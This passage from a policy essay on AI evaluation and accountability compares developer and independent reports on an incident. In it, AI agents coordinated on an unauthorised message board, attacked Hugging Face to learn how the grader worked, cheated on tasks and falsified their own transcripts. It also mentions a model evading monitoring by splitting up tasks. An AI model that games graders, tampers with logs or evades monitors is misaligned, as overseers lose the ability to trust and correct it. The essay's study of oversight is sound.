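| Evidence | Its own systems, staff and records | About 1,300 agent transcripts, the agents' messages, and talks with nine researchers | Its own records |
| Interest | Its reputation and legal position | No fee, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models, and a wish for future access | Its reputation as a victim whose security had failed |
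| Control of the text | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public | Hugging Face |

OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigators could cover. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI requested about whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' misbehavior. That question was fair, but its answer might also take some of the blame off OpenAI. The investigators couldn't examine the earlier incidents, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, or its plans for repairs. OpenAI's conduct was most in doubt on these subjects, and readers have only OpenAI's report about them.

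OpenAI had a much broader right to redact than the narrow one Charnock and colleagues recommend. OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote the agents' reasoning only 30 times, although their private report had contained more than 100 quotations, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how it had trained the main model. The investigators secured a statement at the top of the published report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the text notes.

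OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They disclosed that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some judgment calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Like a developer's admission, this disclosure is credible because few people would volunteer something that reflects badly on themselves. Readers can probably place a good deal of trust in the findings, but should rely less on the tone.

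#### How the evidence grew

The investigators were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 80 transcripts of what individual agents did and reasoned, and OpenAI soon added about 200 more. On a second visit, they tested whether these were enough by picking messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. They wrote in their draft that they might be missing important events.

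OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them a much fuller set, which they estimate covers slightly more than 90% of the activity on the agents' message board. The investigators learned only then that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report based on the first two visits would have been just as independent, but it would have missed this finding, which was one of the main ones.

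OpenAI deserves credit for sharing more when nothing obliged it to. The prospect of publishing next to a report that stressed missing data may also have encouraged it to do so. Charnock and colleagues propose a firmer rule, under which a developer gives evaluators any further access they ask for unless it gives them a specific reason for refusing.

Even so, the investigators couldn't run the model that drove the attack, which OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using. They had far too much text to read in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, although other copies of it had taken part in the attack. They found that it sometimes described malicious acts too charitably, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Outside investigators who rely on a developer's model to do their reading are less independent than their contract suggests.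 Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check.

#### Where the accounts agree and differ

OpenAI and Wijk et al. agree that an internal research model did most of the damage, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller role. Both found that the agents had coordinated through a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that tasks with no apparent solution made them more likely to cheat. Both also found that the agents tried much harder to deceive the automated scorer than to deceive people. But the two reports' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both relied on OpenAI's records.

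Hugging Face's evidence adds more credibility because it came from separate records and from a company with no reason to protect OpenAI. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 about stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response to the attack and had come across the name of an OpenAI server. It also reported cutting off the attackers on July 13, which matches what Wijk and colleagues saw in the transcripts.

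The two August reports differ most on the agents' motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and described the attempt on Hugging Face as an example. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. By their account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because the agents wrongly believed it would check how they had got their answers. Several hundred agents took part, so both motives may have been present.

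This disagreement matters because hiding the answers better would help if the agents wanted the answers, but would do little good if they already had them and wanted to disguise their cheating. In that case, developers should worry more about whether their models are learning to fool whatever checks them. OpenAI's version is also slightly more comfortable for OpenAI, because it makes the attack look like an extreme case of a problem that every developer has. Wijk and colleagues' version seems more convincing, because they support it with a detailed reconstruction of what the agents wrote.

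The reports also seem to conflict over the agents' tampering with records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all of them small tests, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Both statements could be true if they concern different logs, but a reader can't easily tell whether they do. This matters for both reports because both groups relied on transcripts to work out what happened.

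The developer, OpenAI, probably has the better figure for how many ExploitGym tasks are impossible. Wijk and colleagues repeat an estimate of 30% to 40% by ExploitGym's creators. OpenAI looked at many attempts by its models and found that none had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If the models solved the rest honestly, no more than 22% can be impossible. That assumption is uncertain because the models had learned to cheat, but only OpenAI had the results needed to make the calculation.

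#### An admission and an omission

OpenAI's most valuable contribution was its account of the warnings it had missed, which the outside investigators had no mandate to look for. Around May 26, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken over a shared server. OpenAI repaired it and restarted its cyber tests on July 7, the day before the events that led to the attack began.

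OpenAI admitted that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It had little reason to invent this, and it must have expected headlines like Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The admission is therefore strong evidence that the signals occurred, but much weaker evidence that there were no others.

Forlini's report and the one by Wijk and colleagues each contain information that the other lacks. Forlini points out that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents and didn't respond when she asked about them. Wijk and colleagues supply some of the missing detail, reporting that OpenAI told each agent to use only one specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used another route. This makes it harder to argue that the agents misunderstood the task.

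OpenAI called the work by METR and Redwood Research "an independent investigation". Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Both descriptions are accurate. The investigators reached their own conclusions, including one that differs from OpenAI's, but OpenAI controlled most of the decisions that determine whether an assessor is independent. Arnold and Llerena add that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy and research leaders asked the administration to open an investigation with help from independent auditors.

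### Comparing the authors

No author in the table is best in every column. A "joint" report is a single report that a developer and an outside evaluator write and approve together.

| Author | Knowledge and access | Interest | Cost of being caught wrong | Most believable when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand; often short of specialists | Sells nothing, but may want to protect local industry or its own record | Political, and usually slow | It names developers and gives reasons |
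| Developer | The best of both | Strong, in favor of a good result | High for a specific false claim, low for a vague one | It admits a fault |
| Independent evaluator | Often expert, but sees what the developer shows it | Depends on who chooses and pays; may want another invitation | High, because its reputation is its main asset | It controls publication and reports what it couldn't see |
| Joint | Potentially almost as good as the developer's | Mixed, and either side can block a sentence | Shared, so each can blame the other | The authors sign separate parts and record their disagreements |

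The developer is best placed to report facts that only it knows, such as which version of a model it tested and which tests it never finished. It should state them precisely enough that somebody could later prove them false. An outside evaluator is better placed to judge whether the tests were demanding and whether the results justify releasing the model, provided that somebody other than the developer chooses the evaluator, or that the evaluator can at least publish freely. A regulator can compel reluctant companies to cooperate and can compare them with one another, but the public doesn't benefit from this if the regulator keeps its findings secret, as the American federal government largely does.

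A jointly written report combines the developer's knowledge with an outsider's doubts, but it can hide disagreements because both sides have to accept every sentence. If OpenAI and the outside investigators had written a single report, they would have had to agree on one explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They might have chosen one vague enough to cover both views, and readers would not have known that they disagreed.

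Publishing separate reports preserved the disagreement, but it left readers with 128 pages to reconcile. The outside investigators also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't respond to it. It would be better if the authors exchanged final drafts about a week before publication, kept their own texts, and each added a page listing the points on which they still disagree and what evidence would settle them.

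## What happens after a report is published

Even a credible report may not lead to any change. In its report, the invented developer recorded on June 12 that its model could evade monitoring by splitting up a forbidden task, and gave August 15 as the repair date. A citizen reading the published report on August 16 could not tell from it whether the developer had fixed the problem.

### From a finding to a repair

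The entry gives a date but doesn't name anyone who has to meet it. It could name the senior employee whom Charnock and colleagues would hold accountable. They also want the developer to publish a follow-up report stating which recommendations it will adopt and how, and then to report its progress periodically. The developer should also be free to reject a finding. For example, a second monitor might have caught the split tasks an hour later, and the evaluators never saw its alerts. Giving the reason in writing would let other people judge it, and they wouldn't have to guess whether the developer disagreed with the finding, neglected it or fixed the problem without saying so.

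Somebody also has to test the repair, preferably not the team that built it, since that team will naturally test the trick it already knows about. The history of the June finding might then look like this:

| Date | Event | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Evaluators find that the model can evade monitoring | Open |
| June 26 | The head of monitoring accepts the finding and promises a repair by August 15 | Open, accepted |
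| August 14 | The developer reports that the repair is complete | Open, awaiting retest |
| August 28 | Evaluators repeat their 40 original attempts and add 40 new ones; nine of the new ones succeed | Open, repair incomplete |
| October 2 | After a second repair, all 80 attempts fail | Closed, repaired |

A developer that kept this record itself would probably have closed the case on August 14. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a 2026 paper, points out that frontier companies largely control how evaluation results are interpreted and what the public sees. The evaluators should therefore decide the case's status. Even their October verdict doesn't rule out evasion, because 80 failed attempts are compatible with a true evasion rate of nearly 4%.

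Findings from people outside any formal assessment are harder to track. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) argues that flaw reporting for AI systems is far behind that for software security, and proposes a standard report form. A single public list could then include flaws found by both embedded evaluators and students.

### How the Government Accountability Office keeps count

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has for years kept a public list of its recommendations and their status. It can't force an agency to adopt a recommendation, but the agency must tell Congress within 180 days how it will respond. The recommendation stays open until the GAO marks it "closed-implemented" or "closed-not implemented", categories explained in the GAO's *Recommendations*. Anyone can search the GAO's *Recommendations Database*, which lists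 a contact person or office for each recommendation. In November 2024 it held 5,357 open recommendations, 497 of them marked as priorities.

By GAO's own count, agencies implement about 75% of its recommendations within four years. By January 2026, they had implemented 77% of those issued five years earlier, according to the most recent figure, from Legis1, a service that covers Congress. This is a good record for an office without enforcement powers, though the rate counts a minor change to a form the same as a major reform. Implementation can also take many years. In 2008, GAO suggested that Congress tighten the approval of certain Medicaid experiments, and Congress did not act until July 2025, according to GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026). Legis1 reported in August that NASA had made no progress in a year on four priority recommendations, including one on cybersecurity.

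*Data Definitions*, which inspectors general publish on their website Oversight.gov, counts a recommendation as implemented once management has finished every action it considers necessary. If management decides that no action is necessary, that decision completes the process. Read literally, this lets an agency reject a recommendation and have it counted as implemented. The GAO prevents this with a separate category for recommendations closed without action, which an AI tracker should copy.

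The public list works largely because the auditor keeps it. Agencies are less diligent about reporting on themselves. A federal law requires them to publish the status of older recommendations with their yearly budget requests, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, checked 19 major agencies and found that only four fully complied by fiscal year 2022 (*Disclosing Oversight Recommendations*).

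For frontier models, a tracker should report how many findings the developer repaired within, say, 90 days. Four years is much too long a window when a developer may replace a model within months. Retiring a model also shouldn't close its findings, since the successor may well have the same weaknesses. Those findings should move to the successor's list until somebody has tested the successor for them.

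### A company named and a company left out

Face analysis provides an early test of whether publishing bad results changes what companies do. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii could tell a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, and the paper named the companies.

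Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, two companies the first audit had left out.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
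| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and all three improved most for the group the audit had shown they were failing. The audit very likely contributed to this. But the researchers had no earlier scores for Amazon and Kairos, so they could show that those two were still behind but not whether they had also improved. The five companies also differed in other ways, and Microsoft may already have been working on the problem.

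Conditions were also unusually favorable to the auditors. Anyone could buy access to these programs, so Raji and Buolamwini didn't need permission to test them again, and an error rate on 1,270 photographs is easy to understand. A company that ignored the first audit could expect a second one to embarrass it. By contrast, outsiders can repeat a test of the monitoring inside a developer's offices only if the developer lets them back in.

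### The Belfer Center's count of company responses

The broadest evidence on frontier models is much less encouraging. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three colleagues published on November 18, 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations. The reports date from March 2023 to August 2026 and contain 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

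From these, the researchers kept 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk. For each of those, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%.

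Governments did little more with the findings. The team documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

Developers may have acted on some of the 86% of serious findings counted as having no response. A company that repaired a fault without mentioning it, or announced a new safeguard without crediting the evaluators, would count as not having responded. Some findings may also have been wrong, and a finding from August 2026 had less than four months to draw a response before the study came out. *Unmitigated?* (2026) has the same difficulty because it uses public documents to study how the world's largest companies handle AI risks. Its researchers emailed the companies to check that they had the right documents, but still think they probably underestimated what the companies do. Public documents can also lead to overestimates, since a company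 may announce a safeguard that doesn't work. The share of serious findings that led to a working repair could therefore be far above 14%, or somewhat below it.

For the same reason, comparing the 14% with the GAO's 75% would be unfair. The GAO's staff ask agencies for evidence of what they did and may wait years for it, while Casper's team had to rely on what companies chose to publish.

Casper also helped write *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, so the Belfer Center study unsurprisingly favors formal rules for response, repair and follow-up. Its figures support that conclusion reasonably well even if most developers are quietly diligent, because the public can't tell whether developers handled 154 serious findings diligently or negligently. A developer that has fixed a fault needs about two sentences to say so and to credit whoever found it.

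### Penalties for missing and false reports

If publicity isn't enough, a developer that files no report or a false one may face legal penalties. Courts can also punish a company that defies an order, but most developers currently risk only a fine.

| Law | What it penalises | Maximum penalty | Who can act | Earliest enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breaching the duties on general-purpose models; ignoring a formal request for information, or answering it misleadingly | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | August 2026 |
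| California SB 53 | Failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned false statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation | Attorney General, in court | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney General, in court | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, with audit duties from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney General, in court | January 2027 |

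The EU's penalties can be much larger than California's. A developer with €20 billion in yearly turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million in the EU, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which might cost the developer more than the fine.

The American penalties may not deter anyone by themselves. Suppose a promised evaluation costs $300,000 and a developer that skips it has a 10% chance of being caught. Even at the California maximum, the expected penalty is $100,000, so skipping the test saves money. The developer in Europe, with the same chance of being caught, would face an expected penalty of up to €60 million. These are invented numbers, and they leave out damage to the company's reputation, which may well be its main worry.

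It also isn't clear how to count violations. If the invented developer's framework promised 20 evaluations before release and it finished 14, a court could treat the shortfall as one violation and impose up to $1 million, or count each of the six missing evaluations separately and impose up to $6 million. California's penalties apply only to large developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller company that fails to publish its basic transparency report.

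No regulator seems to have announced a penalty under any of these laws by early December 2026. New York and Illinois couldn't have, because their laws aren't yet in force, and the Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months. California's law has been in force for 11 months, and there has been at least one public accusation under it. In February, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when such a model could also act autonomously over long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

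OpenAI had published its framework voluntarily before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The law made it a violation for a company to break its own framework, so the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law as well as a promise, which counts in the law's favor. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence in dispute and then defended itself with its own reading of it. An attorney general with a limited budget might reasonably decide not to spend it on a dispute over what the sentence meant.

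### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets dates but no penalties. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors should receive both sets of reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

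This is a sensible design. The internal team and the board committee are both supposed to make sure that repairs happen, a step that many frameworks leave vague. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so six companies could have audits that can't be compared. The text does say that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

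At first the accord had no timetable. Trump then created an interagency "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

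On December 3 the task force met representatives of the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and they agreed on dates. The White House's wording, which CNA quotes, is firmer for some milestones than for others. The companies "agreed" to hire an auditor and "committed" to minimum standards, but only "will aim" to have a board committee meet.

| Milestone | Date | What the public could verify | What it couldn't |
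|---|---|---|---|
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | That the auditor exists, if the company names it and the auditor confirms | The auditor's access, fee and findings, unless somebody publishes them |
| Form an internal team | December 31, 2026 | The company's word that it has one | Whether the team can delay a release |
| Announce a process for internal controls | December 31, 2026 | The announcement | Whether staff follow the process |
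| Have minimum internal standards in place | January 31, 2027 | The text, if the company publishes it | Whether the standards are demanding, and whether the company meets them |
| Have a board committee review compliance | January 31, 2027, as an aim | Perhaps who sits on the committee | What the directors saw and decided |

The announcement of a process is public by nature, but the public will know whether the other milestones have been met only if the companies volunteer the information. The auditors will also start work a month before the minimum standards are due, which is a little odd. The timetable covers only the setup and gives no date for the first audit, published finding or repair.

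OpenAI's arrangements with outside assessors show that an "auditor" might have only limited access to a company. In November OpenAI announced that four research groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) finds that the terms offer much less than the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI will choose which employees it can speak to and may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce will see only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be less extensive than METR had proposed. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, which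 is a reason to discount the article's tone, but its account of the restrictions comes from the companies' own announcements.

OpenAI could perhaps name one of these groups on December 31 and truthfully report that it had met the milestone. But the public may never see the contract that would determine whether the group was checking the controls described in the accord.

Companies that miss a deadline may still have reason to worry. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, so the administration can hurt a company without relying on a penalty in the accord. A company that falsely claims to have hired an auditor might also break the federal ban on deceptive business practices. But the Federal Trade Commission enforces that ban, and its chairman, who helps run the accord, would have to act on the accord's failure. The task force must report on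 AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)), so its report is due in February, just after the second deadline. The report could list which milestones each company had met, but nothing seems to require this.

### Box-ticking and dated promises

The usual complaint about compliance reporting is that it tracks whether companies meet deadlines rather than how well they do the work, and this is partly justified. A company that signed a two-page contract with a friendly auditor on December 31 would be on time, while one that spent two more weeks negotiating proper access would be late. PricewaterhouseCoopers delivered its assessment of Facebook on schedule but missed the problem that mattered. Reporting also takes up time that engineers could spend fixing problems.

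Legislators may also see five ticked boxes and conclude that the problem is under control, when the companies have only appointed some people and written some documents. AI companies have not kept their voluntary promises especially well. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July on an outside review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

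The argument for deadlines is that they make it possible to tell when someone is late. South African officials waited ten months to tell a court that they had missed a deadline, partly because no report was due. Software security offers a more hopeful example. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then normally publishes the details. The team can't fine anyone, but of the 376 flaws it reported under this deadline between 2019 and 2021, the makers had fixed 351 (93%) by early 2022. Many would have fixed the flaws anyway, but probably not as fast.

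Project Zero's deadline differs from the accord's in two useful ways. It applies to the repair itself, which the team can check, and missing it has a consequence that doesn't depend on the company's cooperation. The accord could easily adopt the first feature by adding a third date, perhaps June 30, 2027, by which each auditor must publish how many faults it had found, how many the company had repaired, and how many repairs the auditor had tested. A company could still game those numbers by hiring an auditor that finds few faults, but it would have to explain why its auditor found two when a competitor's found 30.

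Even the present dates are useful if somebody outside the companies keeps track of them. On February 1, a journalist could ask all six companies for the name of their auditor, the text of their minimum standards and the date their board committee met, then publish the answers alongside any refusals.
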